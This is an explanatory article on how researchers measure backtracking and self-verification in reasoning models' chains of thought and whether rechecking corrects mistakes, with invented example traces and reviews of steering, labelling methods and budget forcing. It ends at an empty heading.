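# Backtracking and self-verification in reasoning models: how the behaviour is measured and whether it can be controlled from inside

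## What do backtracking and self-verification look like in a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before it gives a final answer. An ordinary language model can write out steps too, but it usually works forward from the question to an answer and stops. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made reasoning models widely known. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) calls them thinking models. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by the extra time and computation they spend while answering.

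A trace is the full text of one chain of thought. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses separate pairs of tags for the trace and the answer, so researchers can extract the trace and study it alone. Besides forward steps, traces contain many passages in which the model stops, redoes a calculation, drops an approach or restarts the whole problem. These passages often open with a marker word, such as "Wait" or "Hmm", and researchers use marker words to count the behaviour.

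### Why every revision is more text

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one and appends it. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) gives the standard formula, which for a text of three tokens comes to

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

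where the upright bar means "given". Each factor looks only to the left, and nothing in the procedure goes back to replace x₁ once x₃ has made it look wrong. What the model has written, mistakes included, becomes input for the next prediction, and *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) points out that errors therefore carry forward into later output. The only remedy, as Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, is to generate additional tokens. The wrong line stays where it is and a later line has to overrule it.

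Researchers have built some models that can revise an answer without writing out a correction. *SequenceMatch* (2023) adds a backspace action to generation. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains a model to emit a special reset token. The software then hides the earlier text from the user, but that text stays in the model's context. Diffusion text models fill in masked words throughout a passage over several rounds, and they can mask a doubtful word again and replace it. Latent reasoning models work through internal steps without writing them down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in 32% of cases, one such model settled on an answer for several steps and then switched permanently to another. This looks a lot like backtracking, but it leaves no text to read. DeepSeek-R1 and the models made from it have none of these mechanisms,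 and they revise in plain text.

### Two behaviours and one umbrella term

Backtracking means abandoning the current step or approach and either returning to an earlier point or trying another approach. Self-verification means checking a step or answer the model has already written, whether or not anything changes afterwards. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) give "This approach won't work because..." as a typical opening for backtracking and "Let's verify this result by..." for self-verification.

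Self-verification and backtracking overlap when a check fails. Instructions for annotators tend to draw the line where the model gives up its current path. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) counts a step as verification if the model double-checks but has not yet given up the path, and as backtracking once it rejects the path and retreats. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) likewise labels the check as verification and the pivot that follows it as backtracking.

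Some studies define backtracking more loosely than others, which matters when comparing their numbers. Gandhi and colleagues define it as a response to an error that the model has detected. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, require only that the model turn to alternative strategies after following a path or reaching a candidate answer, which it can do even when nothing was wrong. Venhoff and colleagues, who use backtracking as one label in a wider scheme, define it the same way. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, use a still broader definition. They count a word such as "Wait" or "But" straight after an answer as backtracking, although a model that has just written "Wait" may be about to confirm its answer. Where a study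 does not separate backtracking from self-verification, "reflection" is the safer word because it covers both.

Reflection can also be sorted by its result. Corrective reflection turns a wrong answer into a right one, while confirmatory reflection leaves the answer unchanged. Ye and colleagues show a trace of each kind, both from versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained to write longer solutions. In the corrective trace, the model gets a length of zero for the side of a rectangle. It then writes that a rectangle has a nonzero area, goes back and identifies two incompatible expressions for the same squared length in step 20, and reaches the right answer, 141. In the confirmatory trace, the model gets 1/2 on a probability question, then tries two other approaches and gets 1/2 each time.

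### Two neighbours that are something else

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used three prompts to have a model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again in light of the review. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of grade-school word problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds, and the other 2023 models tested also became less accurate. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) still cites this finding for cases where nothing external shows which answers need revising.

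It would be a mistake to read that result straight across to reasoning models. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request for a review may itself bias the model away from a good first answer, and inside a trace nobody makes such a request. Silver and colleagues studied the unprompted case by tampering with half-written solutions. In one, the overtime rate in a wage problem had become 1.5 times normal pay where the problem gave 1.2. Llama 3.3 70B, carrying on from there with no instruction to check, wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and recalculated the rate as $12 an hour. (Llama 3.3 70B is not a reasoning model, so the behaviour does not belong to reasoning models alone.)

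The other related technique is search by an outside program. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), each partial solution is a node in a tree, and an algorithm chooses which nodes to extend. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes a control program that calls the model repeatedly, with a different prompt each time, and works through the tree breadth-first or depth-first. The program can drop a bad branch and leave it out of all later prompts. A reasoning model has to search within a single sequence of text, which Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, describe as sequential, linearized exploration. They contrast it with parallel sampling, where a program draws several separate solutions and selects one. In a single sequence, failed attempts stay in the model's input, so later steps can make use of them, but the model also keeps processing its own mistakes.

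### A short trace with labels

The following trace is invented and much shorter than real ones. The puzzle is to make 72 from 4, 6, 7 and 9, using each number exactly once.

| Step | Text of the trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'll multiply in pairs. 6 × 9 = 54. | Forward step |
| 2 | Check: 54 ÷ 9 = 6, so that's right. | Self-verification that confirms |
| 3 | The other pair is 4 × 7 = 28, and 54 + 28 = 72. So the answer is 6 × 9 + 4 × 7. | Forward step with the slip, then an answer proposal |
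| 4 | Wait, let me add that again. 50 + 20 is 70 and 4 + 8 is 12, which makes 82. | Self-verification that finds the slip |
| 5 | Pairs of products won't do it. Back to the four numbers: 72 is also 6 × 12, and 9 + 7 − 4 = 12. | Backtracking |
| 6 | 6 × 12 = 72, and each number appears once. | Self-verification that confirms |
| 7 | So the answer is 6 × (9 + 7 − 4). | Answer proposal, and the model commits |

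The term "answer proposal" comes from Cheng and colleagues. A sentence qualifies if it contains an answer and the model could plausibly stop within the next couple of sentences. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" qualifies, but "Maybe the answer is X" does not. Step 3 is therefore a proposal, even though it is wrong. Much of the research is about whether the model commits to an answer or reconsiders it right after proposing it.

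Steps 4 to 7 together make up a corrective reflection. In step 4, the model only finds that the sum is wrong, and the puzzle is still unsolved. If the mistake had been of another kind, the model might have been able to fix it by recalculating immediately, without backtracking, as in the wage problem. The faulty sum in step 3 is still part of the input when the model writes step 7. The trace contains three checks and one backtrack but only one "Wait", so anyone counting marker words would find only one reflection.

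### Where reasoning models come from

Developers build a reasoning model from a base model, which has only been trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A rule compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases, and training made attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. A second reward covered the use of the tags, but no reward depended on the content of the reasoning. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rechecked its work more often as training went on, although nobody had shown it how. DeepSeek-R1 itself went through further stages, which added example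 traces and other rewards.

Distillation is a cheaper way to make a reasoning model. Developers fine-tune a model on traces written by a stronger reasoning model, so that it learns to continue text in the same way. DeepSeek distilled R1, which has 671 billion parameters, into models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters based on the Qwen and Llama families. These are small enough for a university group to examine their internals, which is why so many findings about the internals of reasoning models come from distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues studied three of them and left open whether their results carry over to models that went through reward-based training themselves.

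### Inside the model

A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Each layer adds its output to the list it received, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

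A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and each layer moves the point. Researchers assume that some directions in this space represent properties a person could name, such as "about to backtrack". They usually find such a direction by the difference of means, which takes the average hidden state at places where the model backtracks and subtracts the average at other places. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the hidden state without changing it, in the simplest case by measuring how far the point lies along a direction. Steering pushes the point along a direction while the model is writing. Ablation switches off a component, or removes the point's displacement along one direction, to see what the model does without it. Researchers can also learn a large set of directions without labels, on the condition that only a few are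 active on any token. These directions are called sparse features, and the tool that finds them is a sparse autoencoder or, for two models at once, a crosscoder.

Steering comes down to one line:

h′ = h + a·v

Here h is the hidden state of a token at the chosen layer, v is the direction (a list of numbers of the same length as h), a is a number that sets the strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives in place of h. With h = (3, 1) and v = (0, 2), the new state is (3, 2) when a = 0.5 and (3, 0) when a = −0.5. If v points towards backtracking, the model should backtrack more when a is positive and less when a is negative.

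The value of a means little by itself. Venhoff and colleagues scale v to the length of the model's average hidden state, whereas Cheng and colleagues use the unscaled difference between two averages, so a = 1 is a different push in each study. It also matters whether the push is applied at one token or at every token from some point on.

A probe may pick up information that the model never uses. Steering shows that pushing the model's activations along a direction has an effect, but as Cheng and colleagues concede, this does not guarantee that the model relies on that direction as much when it isn't being steered.

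Researchers want to know whether rechecking is useful and whether its frequency can be set from inside the model by a suitable choice of v and a. Cheng and colleagues ran three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks and found that 84 to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed five to nine times on average before stopping. This repetition looks wasteful, but a check that confirms a right answer might have caught a wrong one. The value of controlling the frequency therefore depends on whether the rechecking is useful, because reducing it saves effort only if the lost checks would not have found a mistake.

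## How is the behaviour counted, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Researchers have to count rechecking before they can say whether it is useful or whether steering changes it. They count marker words, have another language model label every sentence, list the answers the reasoning model proposes and look for changes, or draw a graph of how the sentences in a trace depend on one another. Counting words costs almost nothing, while drawing a graph costs about two dollars a trace. These methods can give very different results even on a very short text.

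In the following trace, also invented, a pack of three pens costs €2 and the model has to work out the price of 18 pens.

| | Sentence | Marker word | Backtracking label | Answer proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hmm, 18 pens in packs of three. | Yes | | |
| 2 | I could price one pen, but that's an awkward decimal. | | | |
| 3 | I'll drop that and count packs instead. | | Yes | |
| 4 | There are 6 packs at €2 each, so the answer is €12. | | | €12 |
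| 5 | Wait, is €2 the price of a pack? | Yes | | |
| 6 | Yes, it is. | | | |
| 7 | Hmm, and 6 packs do hold 18 pens. | Yes | | |
| 8 | So the answer is €12. | | | €12 |
| | Result | 3 | 1 | No change |

A human reader would say that the model drops one method in sentence 3 and checks its answer in sentences 5 to 7. The marker words suggest three reflections, the labels give one case of backtracking, and the proposals show no revision. None of the three marker words appears in the sentence where the model changes its method.

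### Marker words

Ward and colleagues, who studied the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, turn the count into a rate:

b = (1/N) · Σ 1[word ∈ B]

N is the number of words in the trace and B is the set of marker words, here "wait" and "hmm". The term after the Σ is 1 for a word in B and 0 for any other word, and the Σ adds these terms over the whole trace. The pen trace has 60 words, three of them in B, so b = 3/60 = 0.05. Dividing by N lets us compare traces of different lengths, but it also means that b falls if the model writes more forward steps and reflects the same number of times.

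The counts depend heavily on the word list. Ward and colleagues use "wait" and "hmm" in the formula, only "wait" when they compare the count with other judges, and "wait" and "but" in a separate test of what their steering direction encodes. Cheng and colleagues use seven words, including "However", "Maybe" and "Another". Many sentences contain "but" or "maybe" without revising anything, so a longer list would produce many false positives if applied to a whole trace. Cheng and colleagues reduce this problem by checking only the word immediately after a proposed answer.

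Even the short list overcounts. Venhoff and colleagues print a trace about drawing hearts from a deck of cards, in which the model writes "Hmm, let's see" right after restating the question, before it has anything to revise.

The list also misses many cases. Cheng and colleagues looked at mid-trace proposals, after which the model kept reasoning and later proposed an answer again. In their three 32-billion-parameter models (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled Qwen), one of the seven words came next in only 52 to 62% of cases. The range was 67 to 78% on AIME 2026 competition problems, but only 38 to 41% on GSM8K's grade-school word problems. Some of the other cases are harmless, because the model just repeats its answer or gets to "Wait" a sentence later. Still, the gap between the two benchmarks suggests that models often recheck easy answers without using any of the seven words. If so, counting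 those words understates rechecking most on easy problems.

Ward and colleagues compared their count with labels from GPT-4o on 300 questions of basic logic, geometry and probability. GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking (the count's precision), and 65% of the sentences it labelled as backtracking contained "wait" (the count's recall). When the researchers read sentences themselves, they accepted about 83% of the keyword hits as real backtracking. Some of the disagreement therefore came from GPT-4o, which had given real backtracking other labels, such as uncertainty.

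The 83% is encouraging, but it covers only sentences that contain the keyword. Ward and colleagues give no figure from human judges for backtracking without the keyword, and they were evaluating their own metric.

### Sentence labels

GPT-4o receives a whole trace and splits it into pieces, labelling each with one of six categories from Venhoff and colleagues: initializing (restating the task), deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, estimating uncertainty, and backtracking. The instructions define backtracking as a decision to change approach, so GPT-4o can identify it in sentences with no marker word, such as sentence 3 of the pen trace.

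The scheme has no category for self-verification. A check that confirms an answer has to be counted as deduction, uncertainty or whichever other category seems closest, so the counts can't show how often a model checks its work.

The line between uncertainty and backtracking is also unclear. In the card trace, the model divides 52 by 6, gets 8.666..., and writes that maybe it should calculate step by step. GPT-4o labelled this as uncertainty, although the model is changing how it does the calculation. A more basic worry is that GPT-4o has to copy out the trace while labelling it, and may alter the text. The labelled version of Venhoff and colleagues' main example, a riddle, contains sentences missing from the original. The paper still contains a note that the two versions don't match. It isn't clear whether GPT-4o added the sentences or the team pasted in a different trace.

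Errors like these matter more because backtracking is rare. Ward and colleagues found it in fewer than 2% of sentences. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 sentences contain backtracking, and a judge finds all 20 but also mislabels 1% of the other 980. The judge then adds about 10 false cases to the 20 real ones, so a third of its backtracking labels are wrong, even though it labels about 99% of all sentences correctly.

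Venhoff and colleagues used their labels to compare five distilled models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with five ordinary models of the same sizes, all from the Qwen and Llama families. Every model answered 100 tasks, drawn at random from 500 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in ten categories, from mathematical logic to creative problem solving. The distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences on average and the ordinary models 14.4. Backtracking, uncertainty and, to a lesser extent, testing examples made up a larger share of the distilled models' sentences, while adding knowledge made up a smaller share. Initializing and deduction made up similar shares in both groups.

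The shares understate how much more often the distilled models backtrack per answer. These models wrote 1.9 times as many sentences, so they would backtrack 1.9 times as often per answer even if the shares were equal, and their share of backtracking is also larger.

The direction of the result is probably right. Backtracking and uncertainty both make up larger shares in the distilled models, and confusing the two only moves sentences from one category to the other, so it can't explain why their total is larger. The exact shares are less reliable. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o produced some false positives and false negatives, and they don't report how often its labels agreed with human labels. They also report a limit of 1,000 tokens per response in their experiments. If that limit applied to this comparison, it cut long traces short and made the average of 27.6 too low.

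### Answer proposals

Cheng and colleagues use a language model as a judge to find answer proposals, because searching for the final answer would miss any answer that the reasoning model proposed and later abandoned. The judge first lists every distinct answer proposed in the trace. Software then tags each sentence that contains one of those answers, and the judge picks out the tagged sentences that are actual proposals. Multiple-choice questions don't need the first step, because the software can search for standalone option letters, skipping phrases such as "A benzene ring" and "I think". Finally, the researchers check by hand that the judge hasn't missed the last proposal in a trace.

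To test the judge, Cheng and colleagues labelled 60 Olmo 3 traces themselves and found 541 proposals. In mathematics, 91% of the judge's selections were right and it found 79% of the proposals. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 87% and 91%. The judge's average precision of 89% is a little above the 83% that Ward and colleagues got for "wait" from their own reading, but finding a stated answer is probably easier than recognizing a change of approach.

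These figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy a little, because Cheng and colleagues used the same 60 traces to refine its instructions, and all 60 came from one of the three models. The errors also don't fully cancel out, so at these rates the judge would report about 14% too few proposals in mathematics and about 5% too many on multiple-choice questions.

The number of proposals is a poor measure of revision, because the judge counts two proposals even if the model states the same answer in two consecutive sentences. Traces with two distinct answers contained 11 to 17 proposals on average, depending on the model, so most of them repeated an earlier answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore also count distinct answers. This is closer to counting revisions, but it misses returns to an earlier answer. A model that goes from 12 to 15 and back to 12 has changed its answer twice, but it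 has two distinct answers, the same as if it had stopped at 15.

This method misses anything that happens before the first proposal, such as the change of plan in sentence 3 of the pen trace. Cheng and colleagues also kept only traces that reached a final answer within 32,768 tokens, which excluded 3 to 9% of each model's traces. The excluded traces may include some of the most unsettled ones, since a model that keeps switching between answers seems more likely than most to reach the limit before it finishes.

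### Graphs of a whole trace

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) turn a trace into a graph, which can also show what happens before an answer appears. They split the text into sentences or parts of sentences and sort these pieces into eight types, such as reasoning, planning and reflection. Reflection here means only a comment on an earlier step, such as "This seems off". They then draw 14 kinds of arrows from earlier pieces to later ones. A "verify" arrow leads from a step to the sentence that starts checking it. A "backtrack" arrow leads from one plan to an alternative plan, and an "attack" arrow leads from a step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. A "support" arrow joins two steps in which the model independently reaches the same result.

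In the pen trace, a backtrack arrow would run from "I could price one pen" to sentence 3, a verify arrow from sentence 4 to sentence 5, and a support arrow from the first €12 to the second. The graph separates the change of method from the check, which none of the other measures can do.

Lee and colleagues applied the scheme to 1,260 traces from three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-oss-120B) and two ordinary ones, on mathematics, science and argumentation tasks. The reasoning models checked intermediate steps 19.1 times per trace and final answers 6.1 times. A method that looked only at answer proposals would therefore miss about three quarters of these checks.

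The graphs provide a second comparison between reasoning models and ordinary ones. For each model, Lee and colleagues counted how often each combination of two pieces and the arrow between them occurs, and measured how far apart two models were on a scale where zero means identical. The ordinary models Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 were 0.083 apart, while their reasoning counterparts, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were only 0.010 apart. Reasoning training seems to make quite different models write similarly. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' results, which came from different labels and mostly different models.

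Two of the researchers agreed closely on how to draw these graphs when they independently labelled the same 31 traces from a preview version of QwQ-32B. Their agreement was 0.89 for the pieces and 0.92 for the arrows on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both started from the same division into pieces, so these figures leave out any disagreement about where to divide the traces.

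The large collection is less reliable because Gemini models labelled it. On the hand-labelled traces, the best Gemini models had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.865 for the pieces but only 0.646 for the arrows, which are needed to count verification or backtracking. When a person checked and corrected 30 of the automatic graphs, the score for arrows was 0.869. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably have been lower if the person had drawn the graphs from scratch.

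Replacing the judge also changes the numbers. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on AIME problems, 49% of the steps the model later rejected or doubted were correct when Gemini models drew the graphs, and 63% when GPT-5.1 did. Under both judges, these steps were correct less often than the steps the model had approved, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

The definition of a backtrack arrow is also rather broad. In one example from the annotation guide, the arrow runs from a plan to consider temperature and gravity to a plan to consider whether a swimming pool is open to the air, which looks more like working through a list than giving anything up. But when a model tries one assumption after another, the arrow between them is labelled "proceed", so counting only backtrack arrows would miss that kind of search.

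A graph describes how the steps in the text connect, but the model's computation may connect them differently. Lee and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B by masking one step at a time and measuring how much the predictions for later steps changed. These scores predicted the graph's arrows barely better than linking each step to its nearest neighbours.

### What a change in the count of "Wait" shows

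Suppose a method deletes every "Wait" and "Hmm" from the pen trace. The rate b falls from 0.05 to zero, but the model still drops its first plan, checks the price and the number of pens, and answers €12. Another method could put "Wait" in front of every sentence without adding any checks. A change in the count of "Wait" therefore shows that the wording changed, but isn't enough to show that the model's revision changed.

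Steering can weaken the link between the word "wait" and backtracking. Ward and colleagues steered the distilled Llama model towards backtracking at three strengths. GPT-4o labelled 62.5% of the "wait" sentences as backtracking at the weakest strength, much the same as without steering, but only 48% at the two stronger ones. Recall stayed between 63 and 68%. If the middle strength had doubled the number of "wait" sentences, the number that GPT-4o labels as backtracking would have risen by only about 45%. The keyword count would have picked up a real increase but greatly exaggerated its size. Ward and colleagues consider the count good enough for their purposes and say that work requiring high precision will need something better.

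Cheng and colleagues likewise treat the chance that a marker word follows a proposal as a limited proxy for the decision to continue, and they also measure how many proposals follow and how long the trace becomes. These two measures capture effort better, but they don't show whether steering affects revision. In most of the unsteered traces, every proposal repeated the same answer, so a model could make far fewer proposals in those traces without revising its answer any less often.

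A more convincing experiment would count how often the model changes its answer with and without steering, and whether each change is from wrong to right or right to wrong. It would also have people label a sample of both sets of traces without knowing which were steered. Benchmark accuracy is a weak substitute for either measurement, because a model that rarely changes its answer could lose most of its ability to do so and still score almost as well.

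## Does the rechecking correct mistakes?

Once a reasoning model has stated an answer, it seldom changes it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. The models had 7 to 685 billion parameters, and four were distilled. A language model marked every candidate answer, and the text between two successive candidates counted as one reflection. People checked 426 of the marked candidates and accepted 94%. Over 90% of the reflections repeated the previous answer, while those that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2%. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one.

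"Confirmatory" includes reflections in which the model repeats a wrong answer, so some of that 90% are failed checks. The text after the first candidate answer used 17 to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but the final answer was right only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more often than the first.

Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the distinct answers in each trace, on science and general knowledge as well as mathematics. Olmo 3 had the highest share of traces with more than one distinct answer, at about 16%, and only 3 to 4% of each model's traces contained three or more.

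These shares depend a lot on whether we count traces or the gaps between consecutive proposals. About one Olmo 3 trace in six contains a revision. But the traces average 10.2 proposals each, so 100 traces contain about 920 gaps, and the distinct answers in them require at least 19 changes. As few as one gap in fifty therefore contains a revision. That share is low mostly because the traces are so repetitive.

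The 2% from Kang and colleagues has a similar problem. A reflection can only be corrective if the answer before it was wrong, and a good model is usually right the first time. A more useful number is the chance that a wrong answer is followed by a right one. This chance was only 4 to 6% in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, which suggests weak checking, at least in small models.

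Both studies also begin their analysis at the first stated answer, so they leave out checks of intermediate steps, which Lee and colleagues found to be most of the checks.

Checks after an answer look even less productive in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, mainly on competition mathematics. In these checks, DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing their format. QwQ corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated earlier reasoning and added little.

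Chen and colleagues give one example of a good correction by DeepSeek-R1. The drawing code supplied with a problem gives a triangle an area of 81, but the problem says that part of the triangle has an area of 288. The model detects the conflict, infers that the coordinates are only for the drawing, and starts over. Traces seldom include the middle step, where the model identifies why something went wrong. This may be changing, since Chen and colleagues report more effective self-monitoring in the newer model MiniMax-M2.

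### Are traces that change course more often right?

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared traces in which the model changes strategy with traces in which it doesn't. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, and saved copies of each model during training. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They used GPT-4o to identify changes of strategy in over a million traces, and 6.31% contained one. For the smallest model, which supplied most of the data, 2.57% of traces with a change of strategy were correct, compared with 16.44% of traces without one.

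They also looked for something narrower, the "Aha!" moment that DeepSeek's researchers had described in R1-Zero. Their definition has three conditions, which apply to one problem and one saved copy of the model:

1. All earlier copies rarely solved the problem.
2. All earlier copies rarely changed strategy on it.
3. In the current copy, traces with a change of strategy are right more often than its traces overall.

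Only 1.79% of samples met all three conditions. That counts against the idea that training produces sudden insights, but it has little bearing on ordinary corrections, because the first condition excludes cases where a model makes a slip on a problem it usually solves and then fixes it.

Most of these models were small and weak. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose only from 31% to 35% on MATH-500 during training, so its failed changes of strategy may have little bearing on how strong reasoning models behave. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran DeepSeek-R1, but their results for it are hard to use. They give its rate of shifts as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. DeepSeek-R1 also got only about 53% of the MATH-500 problems right in their set-up, whereas Chen and colleagues recorded 96% on problems from the wider MATH collection. Something in the prompts, the length limit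 or the scoring probably lowered its score.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* reports the opposite result for Huginn-0125, a latent reasoning model with 3.5 billion parameters that can pass its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly. Its output layers can turn the state after any pass into a prediction, so researchers can see which option the model favours at each point. On 260 four-choice questions with 30 passes each, accuracy was 34% higher in the 32% of cases where the model backtracked than in the others. In 72% of the switches, the model moved away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% of the switches it ended on the right option.

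There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over to written traces. When Huginn-0125 abandons its early leading answer, it drops the result of an unfinished computation that it never wrote down. A reasoning model has normally worked through a whole solution before it proposes an answer, and if that answer is wrong, it stays in the text. The evidence also comes from a single model and a synthetic set of questions.

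### Why the raw comparison settles nothing

Both results compare traces that differ in more than backtracking. Hard problems give a model more reason to backtrack and also make it more likely to end up wrong. In an invented example, a model gets 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones right whether or not it backtracks, but it backtracks more on the hard ones. Its traces with backtracking would be wrong more often than those without, even though backtracking has no effect.

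| | Model backtracks | Model doesn't backtrack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 traces on easy problems | 9 of 10 right | 81 of 90 right |
| 100 traces on hard problems | 18 of 60 right | 12 of 40 right |
| All 200 traces | 27 of 70 right (39%) | 93 of 130 right (72%) |

Anyone who saw only the last row would conclude that backtracking costs 33 points.

The figures from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro show a very similar pattern. Their smallest model changed strategy in 14.3% of its Rush Hour traces, against 2.7% in mathematics and 1.2% in crosswords. So about 46,000 of its 55,000 traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, a puzzle it almost never solved, and this explains most of the drop in accuracy from 16.44% to 2.57%. On the crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often than those without (20% against 10%).

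A better comparison uses repeated attempts at the same problem. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did this, the gap in mathematics shrank from 18.4 points to about 8.3. The apparent benefit on crosswords fell from 10.5 points to 3.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero in their data.

Even the remaining 8.3 points don't show that changing strategy does harm. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times and goes wrong in 50 attempts. It backtracks in 20 of those and repairs 10. The 20 traces with backtracking are right 50% of the time and the other 80 are right 62.5% of the time, yet backtracking has raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 60%. Attempts that need a change of strategy are already going badly, and controlling for the problem doesn't remove that difference.

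The bias can also make rechecking look helpful. Kang and colleagues found that models propose more answers per trace on easier benchmarks, where the first proposal comes early and the model then keeps confirming it. The number of confirmations would therefore correlate with accuracy even if confirming had no effect, because easy problems get more of it. The same problem applies to the latent model's higher accuracy, because the questions on which it switched may differ from the rest.

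To find out what rechecking does, researchers have to change the amount of it and leave the problems alone.

### Making the model look again

The simplest way to get more rechecking is to stop the model from finishing. In *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, then used what they call budget forcing. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes it, the software blocks the marker that ends the trace and appends "Wait", and can do this two, four or six times. The published version of *s1* reports that accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 50% to 57%, and claims that the extra check often fixes incorrect steps. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to about two more correct answers.

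Later tests suggest the effect is fragile. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the s1 model's accuracy rises with the fourth "Wait" and falls with the fifth. The smooth link between length and accuracy in the original work comes mainly from the other half of budget forcing, which cuts traces short. Stopping a model early lowers its accuracy, but this doesn't show that forcing it to continue helps.

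*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) covers versions of a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, again with up to eight extensions. One version did not get worse through the sixth extension but dipped at the eighth, while another got worse throughout. The researchers rotated "Wait" with phrases such as "But hold on" to keep the model from repeating itself endlessly. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, tried the technique on several model families and likewise found that it helps only in some cases.

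Forcing a "Wait" also makes a model continue when it was ready to stop. In the traces from Cheng and colleagues, a marker word followed the final proposal in roughly 2% of cases or fewer. Budget forcing therefore doesn't measure the value of the checks a model makes unprompted.

Researchers can also ask for a more thorough review. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut each trace right after that answer. They then used instructions and examples to prompt the model to look for the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model reached the right answer in 43 cases. This is far better than five changes of format, but all 62 answers were wrong, and a prompt to find the cause of a failure reveals that. After right answers, the same prompt might lead the model to change many of them to wrong ones.

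D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let a model answer, then queried it again, whether its answer was right or wrong, with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." In mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers but also turned 23,500 right answers into wrong ones.

The second pass corrected about twice as many answers as it made wrong because there were about twice as many wrong answers as right ones to start with. It corrected 23% of the wrong answers and made 23% of the right ones wrong. At the same rates, a model with 90% accuracy would gain about 2 points and lose about 20. A stronger model would surely have different rates, but the arithmetic helps explain how a second pass can help a weak model and lower the accuracy of a strong one, as it did for GPT-4 in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

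Outside mathematics, *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent trick questions that obey explicit rules. After each failure, the model had to explain what went wrong and try again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but it couldn't have fallen, because items that had already passed stayed in the count. For 81% of the failures the researchers categorized, the model broke the same kind of rule again. This was also prompted revision. The models were told which items had failed, which is more help than a model gets when it checks its own trace.

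### Taking the words away

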